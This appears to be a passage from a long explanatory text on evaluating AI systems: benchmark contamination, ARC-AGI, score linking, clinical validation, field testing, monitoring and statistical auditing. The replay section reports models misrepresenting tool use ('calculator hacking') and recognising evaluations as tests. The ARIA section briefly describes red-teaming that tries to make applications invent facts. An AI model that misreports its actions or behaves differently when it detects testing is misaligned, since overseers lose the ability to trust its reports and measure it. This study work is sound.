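The most direct remedy for contamination is to use questions newer than the model's training data. LiveBench, which White, Dooley and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes material from recent competitions, research papers and news articles. Its organisers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month. At launch, no model scored above 70%. LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), collects programming problems from contest websites and records when each one appeared, so a tester can count only the problems published after a model's training data ended.

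In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), Zhang, He and colleagues applied the idea to the kind of bug reports used in SWE-bench, using an automated process to collect recent reports and set up the software needed to test each repair. An agent that solved about 43% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified solved only about 19% of the new ones. Contamination may explain part of this difference, but the new tasks also come from many more programs, some of which may be harder to repair.

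Generated variants don't depend on recent material. *MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to rewrite 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition over five rounds and a set of programming problems over ten. After each round, two models attempted the new questions. The system then revised its method of writing questions to lower the average score and widen the gap between the two models.

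On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell from 90% to 33%. But when a stronger model checked the final questions for validity, relevance to the intended skill and reliable scoring, only 70% passed all three checks. DeepSeek-V3.1 missed about 20 of the 30 questions, and around nine of the 30 failed a check, so faulty questions may account for a large part of its apparent failures. The checks are also uncertain, because people agreed with the stronger model's overall verdict only 80% of the time.

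The rewriting also changed what the questions measure. One original problem asks for the number of ways to place chips on a grid so that no more will fit. Its final variant uses a smaller grid but adds a rule that excludes some of the arrangements, so it partly tests whether a model follows instructions.

A search that favours questions with a large gap between two models also tends to exaggerate the difference between them. On the programming problems, the search used Claude Sonnet 5, which also wrote the questions, and GPT-5.4. Claude's lead grew from 25 points on the original problems to 55 on the final ones. Because of how the questions were selected, this test gives a poor estimate of Claude's real lead.

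Organisers can also keep the questions secret, though they must then run every model themselves. If a company hosts the model, it receives the questions during the test, so the organisers have to trust it not to use them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found no clear difference in saturation between four private benchmarks and 56 public ones, but four are too few to show that secrecy has no effect. Secrecy can't stop models from getting better at the task.

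| Source of questions | Who bears the cost | Renewal | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent material | Organisers, plus the contest sites and programmers whose work they collect | Monthly, or as material appears | Difficulty changes with the supply |
| Generated variants | Organisers, for model use and checking | On demand | Faulty questions and bias towards models in the search |
| Secret questions | Organisers, for writing questions and running models | When organisers write more | Hosted models expose them during a test |
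| A new version of the whole test | Organisers, for a complete redesign | Every year or more | Old and new scores measure different things |

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI series shows how quickly a complete redesign can wear out. In the first version, which François Chollet published in 2019, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The second version has harder puzzles of the same kind. In the third, a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and must discover the goal by trial and error.

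| Version | Launch | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | below 5% (leading models at launch) | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The first version remained difficult for about five years. Success rates on the third rose from almost zero to more than 60% in six months. The third version couldn't distinguish between the leading models at launch because it was too hard, and the first now can't because it is too easy.

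Scores on the same version can also differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the series, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. The higher score shows what Astra can do with suitable software. The foundation uses the standard-harness score to compare Astra with other companies' models.

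### Linking two versions

The simplest way to compare scores after replacing questions is to run the old models on the new version of the test. Organisers often can't do this because a company has withdrawn an old model or running it again costs too much. They can still link scores across the two versions if some questions, called anchors, appear in both.

The calculation uses the item response formula in its simplest form, the Rasch model, in which all questions separate strong and weak models equally sharply (a = 1). Rearranged, it gives the difference between a model's ability θ and a question's difficulty b from P, the share of right answers:

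θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose two versions of the clinic's test share 100 anchor messages, all with a difficulty of 0 to keep the arithmetic short. Model A took the old version last year and was right on 73% of the anchors. Model B takes the new version and is right on 88% of the anchors, but on only 62% of the new messages. The link has three steps:

1. **Place both models on the old scale.** A's ability is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.0. B's is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2.0.
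2. **Place the new messages on the same scale.** B's score on them gives θ − b = ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5. Since θ is 2.0, their difficulty is about 1.5.
3. **Estimate the missing score.** On the new messages, A would be right with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(1.0 − 1.5))), or about 38%.

On the same new messages, the estimates are 38% for A and 62% for B, which suggests that the model improved. Comparing A's 73% on old messages with B's 62% on new ones would make it look as if the model had become worse.

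With a hundred anchors, the difference in ability is 1.0, give or take about 0.8, so B is probably better but may be only slightly so. Using B alone to measure the new messages is also risky. If B does unusually badly on one type of message, the calculation will rate those messages as hard for every model. Organisers should run several models on the new questions.

Contaminated anchors can reverse the conclusion. Suppose B is no better than A but has memorised some anchors, which raises its score on the anchors from 73% to 88%. The calculation still gives B an ability of 2.0 and the new messages a difficulty of 1.5, but the correct figures are 1.0 and 0.5. It therefore underestimates A's score on the new messages, which would be 62%, the same as B's. Organisers can look for anchors that have become much easier than the others since the last version and stop using them to link the versions.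 This check won't detect a leak that affected all the anchors together.

### A scale that grows

Wang and colleagues use the same formula in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, their test that grows when needed. It covers four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following detailed instructions and keeping to a correct answer when a user objects.

For each behaviour, nine open models attempted each candidate question 40 times. The researchers kept questions on which at least one of these reference models succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time. This left between 183 and 416 anchors per behaviour, whose difficulties the researchers then fixed. When a new model arrives, the program repeatedly chooses the question that will reveal most about its ability. This is one the model has about a 50% chance of passing, because a question it would almost certainly pass or fail reveals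 very little.

If the new model falls outside the range of the reference models, a search program builds harder or easier questions by combining a basic request with complications, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection. It scores each question by

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the share of attempts the new model passes. The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and falls to 0 at 0% or 100%. The nine reference models then answer the new questions too, which places them on the old scale.

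To test the scale's stability, Wang and colleagues removed one reference model at a time and recalculated the difficulties. The order of the questions hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978, and the removed model's ability moved by at most 0.08. The difficulties of individual questions were less stable, typically shifting 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as chance would produce if the Rasch model were exactly right. The Rasch model therefore fits these data only approximately.

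They then placed five new models on the four scales, and seven of the 20 results fell outside the range of the reference models. One was Phi-4-reasoning-plus's result for keeping to a correct answer. The program first estimated the model's ability at 1.78, while an estimate from all the anchors was 3.13. After the search added 50 questions, the two estimates were 2.35 and 2.96, which still differ by 0.6 although each has a reported standard error of 0.04 or less. The standard errors are calculated as if the question difficulties were exact, so they greatly understate the uncertainty at the ends of the scale.

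The nine reference models are fairly small. If all of them fail a new question on every attempt, organisers can tell that it is hard but not how hard. The method can therefore extend the scale upwards only to questions that some reference model occasionally answers correctly. This limit matters for testing the strongest models, so organisers would have to add stronger reference models over time.

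### When to retire a test

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. In stagnation, the leading models are tied far below the test's maximum score, so better models may still score higher.

Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the standard error (SE) of that gap:

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The saturation index, S, is close to 1 when the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores is small compared with the uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, the researchers calculate the standard error as if a test of n questions had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 90%. With 100 effective questions, the standard error is about 4 points and S is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000, the standard error is 0.4 points and S is practically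 zero. When the researchers used full test sizes for their benchmarks, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although their order changed little. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

With the standard settings, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was already 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. In a joint analysis of all the factors, age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with size is partly built into the measure, because larger tests have smaller standard errors. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example, but its first version is no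 longer one.

A saturated test may simply mean that models have mastered the task. It can then stay in use as part of a regression suite, where a falling score would be a useful warning. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, give seven reasons to consider retirement. Three are saturation, contamination and a high rate of errors in the answer key. The other four are:

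- **Statistical bias:** a model can score well by favouring the most common answer.
- **Obsolete task:** nobody needs the skill any more, or models have solved it.
- **Invalid assumptions:** the test no longer resembles real use.
- **Semantic drift:** the meaning of the labels has changed.

They set no thresholds and expect users to develop them case by case. Contamination or wrong labels may require only partial retirement, in which organisers remove or correct the affected questions and publish the rest as a new version. An obsolete task usually means retiring the whole test.

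San Joaquin and colleagues divide the process of retiring a benchmark into assessment, reporting and notification. The report should give the reasons, name the parts that are still valid, suggest a replacement and explain how to read old results. Organisers should then announce the decision where they first published the benchmark, and users should give the version number with every score. Companies have little reason to abandon a test that makes their models look good, and some benchmarks no longer have maintainers. The researchers therefore propose that outside bodies, such as the European Union's AI Office, publish lists of retired benchmarks and let developers appeal.

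At the clinic, the new rule on fever in pregnancy is an example of semantic drift. The nurses would relabel the messages the rule affects, replace any messages that have leaked into training data and publish the result as version 2. Before shutting down the current model, the developers should run it on version 2 so that they can compare its score with the next model's.

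## Testing under real conditions of use

Even a renewed test contains messages that someone has already collected and cleaned. In daily use at the clinic, a message may arrive in two parts or with a photograph the software can't open, and a nurse who has seen twenty false alarms that morning may ignore the next one. Developers can add these conditions to their tests in stages.

| Stage | Data that go in | What testers compare | What it can miss |
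|---|---|---|---|
| Validation at another site | Another organisation's records | Accuracy there and the developer's own figures | Effects on staff, and outcomes nobody recorded |
| Silent running | Live inputs, with the model's answers hidden from staff | The model's answers and the existing process | How people react to the answers |
| Limited release | Live inputs at a few sites or for some users | Results with and without the model | Rare failures, and problems at other kinds of site |
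| Monitoring with sampled human review | Inputs and outputs from everyday use | The model's answers and reviewers' judgements | Errors outside the sample or invisible in the records |
| Replay | Stored requests to an earlier version | Responses from the old and new versions | New kinds of request, and users' reactions to the new version |

### A sepsis model at other hospitals

In external validation, researchers test a finished model on data from an organisation that took no part in building it. A well-known case involves a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released it in 2018. The model continually updates each patient's risk score, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

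Researchers usually judge a sepsis prediction model by its AUROC, the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and about seven in eight of these were false alarms.

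Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the gap came from Epic's use of billing codes to identify sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that this definition was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor already suspected an infection.

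Results also varied by hospital. Other external validations of the first version produced values from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems:

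| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the results were close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. On the same patients, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But each health system had tuned the second version on its own past patients, so the study can't show how well that version works without local tuning.

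Validation at one hospital isn't enough for another. Michigan needed a threshold as low as 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied Emory's threshold of 37.

The last row also changes how to read the others, because the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before the model could give a reliable score. It gives none in the first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining 69.9% of cases, so it gave a useful alert for only about 42% of all sepsis cases there (0.60 × 0.699).

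False alarms remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Ninety-five health organisations used the second version as of August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first.

### Running a model silently

In silent running, the model processes live inputs but staff don't see its answers. At the clinic, the new model would sort each message as it arrived while the nurses kept sorting by hand. Developers would compare the two sets of decisions and ask a second nurse to judge the disagreements. They would also find practical faults, such as messages that reach the model an hour late.

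Because nobody acts on the answers, the model can't influence the outcomes that developers use to judge it, as it could if users saw them. In the sepsis study, a patient with failing organs counted as a case only if clinicians had also ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Suppose the model raises an alert for 100 patients who have failing organs but no infection. If the alerts persuade doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 20 of them, the records will show 20 correct predictions. If the model misses a patient's sepsis and no clinician recognises or treats it, the patient won't count as a case, so the records won't show the error.

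Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts, so the new version produced them while the old one ran in the background. Only the new version's alerts could influence doctors' orders, so any resulting distortion would have favoured it in the comparison. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which is evidence against a large distortion.

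Silent running also can't show whether staff would respond to an alert or whether patients would benefit. The sepsis study used live alerts but didn't measure patient benefit either.

### Limited release in clinics

In a limited release, some people use the model for real work while others continue without it. Google's early trials in Thailand showed how much an accuracy test can leave out. Its program checked photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, and had matched specialists on stored images. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) draws on observations of the program in use at 11 clinics in 2018 and 2019 and on interviews with the nurses.

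The program rejected unclear photographs without grading them. Many clinics had no room they could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the pictures came out dim. In the first six months, the program rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Patients with rejected images might have to see a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could read the picture. A program that rejects 21% of images and is right on 95% of the rest grades only 75% of all images correctly (0.95 × 0.79).

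The program also needed an internet connection to upload each image. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a positive result could mean a long trip to a hospital. None of these problems would have appeared in a test on stored images.

That study is old, but language models need the same kind of trial. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025), in partnership with OpenAI, tested one at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. During a visit, the model processed the clinician's notes and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with an explanation if it detected a possible mistake. The study covered 39,849 visits, and only some clinicians had access to the model.

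Independent physicians then reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The share of patients who later said they weren't feeling better did not differ significantly between the groups.

The comparison measures the clinician and the model together, which is what matters to a patient. But the reviewers worked from written notes, so if the model also led clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better record-keeping.

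### Three kinds of test in one programme

Before anyone depends on a system, evaluators can field test it by recruiting people to use it for ordinary purposes in a controlled setting and observing them. *Reality Check* (2025) notes that contamination is less likely in field testing than in benchmarks, because developers can hardly anticipate what thousands of participants will type.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines field testing with two other methods in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). According to the programme's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing uses scripted prompts to confirm what an application can do, red teaming stress-tests its safeguards, and field testing shows how people normally use it.

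*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. A TV guide had to avoid revealing plots, just as another system might have to protect private data. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, and a travel planner had to avoid giving false information.

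The three methods produced very different conversations. One scripted prompt to the meal planner was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". Red teamers tried to make the travel planner invent places or give impossible directions, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers planned a trip or meal of their own, continued until they had what they needed, and filled in a questionnaire.

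Trained annotators also assessed the conversations. NIST converted all the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk that an application is unreliable or unfit for its purpose. NIST (2025) published the results for three applications:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
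| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application's overall score is the highest of its three scores. The travel planner looked nearly faultless on scripted prompts but worse with people, while the meal planner showed the opposite pattern. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest three explanations for the meal planner's results: users may have overlooked faults, the application may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use.

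Judging by the detailed scores, the first explanation accounts for at most part of the difference. Field testers gave the meal planner 2.03, and annotators gave the same group of conversations 3.56, so users may well have missed some faults. But annotators gave the scripted conversations 6.30, so most of the difference remains when annotators do all the scoring, although they did not answer exactly the same questions about both groups.

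Field testers gave the TV guide 0, the best possible score, when asked whether it had revealed spoilers. Annotators gave the field conversations 3.26 for violations of the application's rules. Part of the gap may be because the annotators also counted cases in which the guide withheld harmless information. Users who haven't seen a series may also fail to recognise a spoiler.

The pilot's published scores use ratings from only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, although *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled for the red teaming. Greenberg and colleagues give no margins of error and advise against ranking the applications. The field testers also had nothing at stake, since they did not have to eat the meal or take the trip. NIST describes the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions".

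Thirty of the best-scoring red teamers qualified for a second exercise, at a security conference in October 2024. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an unpublished report of 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run evaluations like ARIA.

### Monitoring after release

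Once a model is in general use, developers rarely know the right answer to every input. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that correct labels may arrive late or never. At the clinic, nurses open every message the model marks as urgent, so they notice false alarms. But they may never learn that the model missed an urgent message if the patient went to a hospital instead.

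Developers can estimate the number of such misses by asking people to review a random sample. Suppose the model marks 9,000 messages "can wait" in a month. Nurses review 300 of these and find three that were urgent. The estimate is 1%, or 90 missed messages, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 260. With a sample of this size, developers can detect a serious decline in the model's performance but not a small one.

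Complaints are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If the old model made 200 errors a month and patients reported 5% of them, the clinic would receive 10 complaints. If a new version made 100 errors but added a reporting button that raised the reporting rate to 20%, complaints would double to 20 even though errors had halved. Users also won't report wrong answers that they believe.

Developers monitoring a system can inspect the model and its records. Vadlamani and colleagues note that outside researchers, by contrast, usually have to send inputs and study the outputs. Outsiders can still measure differences that a company has overlooked or not published.

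An early example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong on at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after the results had become public and added two companies:

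| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Repeat audit, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions and improved substantially. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had error rates like those of the other three before it was published. This suggests that public attention to a company's own product contributed to the improvement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Amazon and Kairos have no earlier scores and may have been improving as well. The repeat audit also used the same photographs, so it can't show how much of the improvement extended to other faces. These programs are long out of date, but comparing companies named in an earlier audit with companies that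 weren't is still a useful way to design an audit.

### Replaying real requests

A developer with a model already in use can build tests from its traffic, for example by collecting requests that an earlier model handled badly. OpenAI does this in a set of evaluations called Challenging Prompts. Such a collection works well as a regression suite, but it overrepresents difficult requests.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes an alternative that OpenAI developed. The method cuts off recent conversations with the old model after a randomly chosen user message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies serves as a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model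 is released, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The test used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. For kinds of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after a release, replay predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. Challenging Prompts was correct 54% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

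Replay did less well against a forecast that assumed nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its overall score was no better. Eleven categories changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and replay was more accurate in eight of them, but a developer can't know before release which categories will change that much.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

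To find the cause of the forecasting errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through GPT-5.4 itself. Since the model and the requests now matched real use, any remaining difference had to come from the replay software. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Despite these errors, replaying conversations through an earlier release would have revealed calculator hacking, a new kind of misbehaviour, before users encountered it.

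Replayed requests also look less like tests to a model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to online services. A second model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them,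 close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Replay can't include requests that nobody has made yet. It also produces only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't show how a user would respond to the new model or where the conversation would lead. Even a replay of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

For privacy, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to improve models with their data, and removed identifying details. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts, and conversations with attached files, which its software couldn't process. If people prefer temporary chats for sensitive subjects, the forecasts may miss failures on those subjects.

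Outside researchers have no access to such records. Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on these chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. With the public data, the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in a given category 63.9% of the time.

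## What can be concluded from tests chosen to find failures

The clinic's model failed on half of the thirty messages the tester invented, but on only 5% of ordinary messages. The 5% error rate is the one patients can expect, because the 50% rate depends on what the tester chose to write.

Testers who look for failures choose how much of the test each group of cases makes up. The model is wrong on 60% of real messages from relatives and 3.9% of the others. It would therefore fail 9.5% of a test in which a tenth of the messages came from relatives, and 32% of a test in which half did. A developer comparing the two results might think the model had become three times worse, although only the mix of messages had changed.

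A search that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret, because the testers may have been weak. Suppose the clinic thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a serious failure mode, which a strong team would find 90% of the time and a weak team 20%. If a strong team finds nothing, that probability falls to 9% (0.05 / 0.55), but after a weak team finds nothing it is still 44% (0.40 / 0.90). The clinic rarely knows how strong its team is. At Redwood Research, researchers found blatant failures that their contractors had missed.

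Testers can still draw valid conclusions if their claims match how they chose the cases. They can show that a weak group exists, forecast rare failures in a larger set of similar inputs, or convert their results back into an ordinary failure rate.

### Two hypotheses about one search

Zhou and colleagues designed a statistical test for audits in which the auditor, a person or a program, chooses each case after seeing the earlier results. They test two null hypotheses rather than estimate an average. A null hypothesis is a claim that researchers keep until the evidence against it is strong enough.

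The model's null hypothesis is that it has no failure mode:

for every subgroup S with μ(S) ≥ ε, V(S) ≥ q

As before, μ(S) is a subgroup's prevalence, V(S) is the model's average score on it, and ε and q are the thresholds that define a failure mode. Strong evidence against this claim means the model has at least one failure mode. It doesn't identify the worst subgroup or show how poorly the model performs on it.

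The null hypothesis is that an auditor searching within a budget of m cases will settle on subgroups that score below q and keep choosing such subgroups from then on. The model passes this particular audit if there is strong evidence against this hypothesis.

The two hypotheses can't both be true, because an auditor can't settle on a failure mode that doesn't exist. They are both false if the model has a failure mode that this auditor would never find, so a pass doesn't prove that the model is sound.

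### Testing by betting

To measure the evidence against the model, the auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on each case that the model will do badly. Let q be 0.8, and let the auditor bet that accuracy in the chosen subgroups is really 0.6. Each result multiplies the auditor's money by

(probability of the result if accuracy is 0.6) / (probability of the result if accuracy is 0.8)

A failure multiplies the auditor's stake by 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If the true accuracy is exactly 80%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true accuracy is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.875 and the auditor tends to lose. The auditor can't gain an advantage by choosing which subgroups to test when the model has no failure mode.

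Suppose the auditor switches between messages from relatives, dictated messages and messages in a second language, and the model gets 12 of 30 cases wrong. The auditor then has 2¹² × 0.75¹⁸, or about $23. This exceeds the usual threshold for a 5% risk of a false alarm, 1 / 0.05 = 20, so the auditor can reject the model's null hypothesis. With 11 failures in 30 cases, the auditor would have only about $8.70.

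In a game that is at best fair, a player who starts with one dollar has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, a player who planned to stop at $20 would end with more than one dollar on average, which is impossible in such a game. The 5% limit covers the whole audit, however long it lasts, so the auditor can check the total after every case and stop as soon as it reaches 20, or continue after a disappointing start. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this. Someone who recalculates a p-value after every case and waits for a significant result will eventually get one, even if the null hypothesis is true.

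The auditor must still choose the subgroup and the bet before seeing the model's answer, and must count every case. The auditor must also draw the cases at random from that subgroup, so the tester's thirty invented messages would not qualify. An auditor could use them to decide that relatives' messages are worth checking, then draw real ones from the mail. If no real inputs exist yet and the auditor generates them, Zhou and colleagues advise describing the result as a finding about the generated inputs. A weak subgroup among those inputs may be rarer than ε in real use.

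The answer key must also be correct. If the nurses often mislabelled dictated messages, the auditor could win $20 by betting against a subgroup that the model handles well.

### Better bets

How quickly the evidence grows depends on how well the bet matches the subgroup. The auditor would typically need about ten cases to reach $20 on relatives' messages, where the model is right only 40% of the time, and about 29 cases on a subgroup where it is right 60% of the time. At 75% accuracy, the subgroup still counts as a failure mode, but the auditor's money tends to shrink, because a bet on 60% accuracy makes money in the long run only when accuracy is below about 71%.

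Zhou and colleagues therefore let the auditor replace the fixed 0.6 with an estimate based on earlier results. They also address the losses an auditor can take before finding a weak subgroup. After 20 correct answers, the auditor has only about a third of a cent left and would have to multiply it by more than 6,000 to reach $20. If the auditor had instead divided the dollar equally among 50 bets, one starting at each of the first 50 cases, the two cents reserved for case 21 would still be there and would only have to be multiplied by 1,000.

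Zhou and colleagues tried these versions on 448 science questions, with simulated models whose weaknesses they had chosen. The version with both improvements was the best at detecting a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who already knew where the weakness lay needed only 15 to 25 cases.

### Why a pass takes longer

An auditor can report a failure mode at any time but must spend the whole budget before declaring a pass. Suppose two audits, each with a budget of 40 cases, have identical results for the first 39, and only one finds a failure mode on the last case. The auditors could not have told which one it would be from the earlier results. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a pass before the budget runs out, it also has at most a 5% chance of correctly declaring one that early.

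From the 40th case on, the auditor also makes a second series of bets, that the model does well. If the auditor bets on 90% accuracy, a correct answer multiplies the money by 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 and a failure multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. Reaching $20 takes at least 26 correct answers in a row, or 33 cases if one of them is a failure. The bets against the model continue at the same time, and the audit ends when either total reaches $20. If neither does before the auditor runs out of cases, the result is inconclusive.

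The budget should be larger when failures would be more harmful or when the auditor is looking for rarer subgroups. It can also represent the number of cases a typical user would try. A pass would then mean that such a user, searching the same way, would probably not settle on a failure mode.

A pass implies general robustness only if the auditor is certain to eventually concentrate tests on failing subgroups if any exist, and even then only as the budget grows without limit. A program can meet this condition by sampling widely and learning from the results which inputs are likely to fail. A person who follows hunches can't guarantee this, but may find a failure mode much sooner. Zhou and colleagues recommend using both approaches. In their simulations, sampling plans fixed in advance often passed models with a known weakness. Those passes were mathematically correct because the audits had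 not found the weakness, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the models were sound.

### An audit of clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues also tested a real system, in which a language model reads hospital notes and extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing, substance use and family contacts. Experts had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system's output matched the experts' answers in 88% of them. Agreement was 58% on whether a patient was high priority and 68% on the patient's contacts, but up to 100% in other categories.

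The researchers set the threshold q at 83%. The overall figure was 88%, but 11 of the 28 categories were below the threshold. No single category counts as a failure mode, because each makes up only 3.6% of the comparisons and the researchers set a minimum prevalence of 5%. The two worst categories combined exceed that minimum, so together they count as a failure mode.

An automated auditor started with 20 random comparisons and then chose more, up to 400 in total. It had to use 40 before it could begin to test for a pass. It did not know the system's accuracy in each category, but it learned to pick cases from the weak ones. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor chose it was −0.84. The version with both improvements again needed the fewest cases, apart from an auditor that knew the weak categories in advance.

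Every auditor in these experiments was a program, so it is still unknown whether the method works as well when people choose the cases. People may also find it harder to pick cases at random from a subgroup they can only describe loosely.

### Forecasting rare outputs

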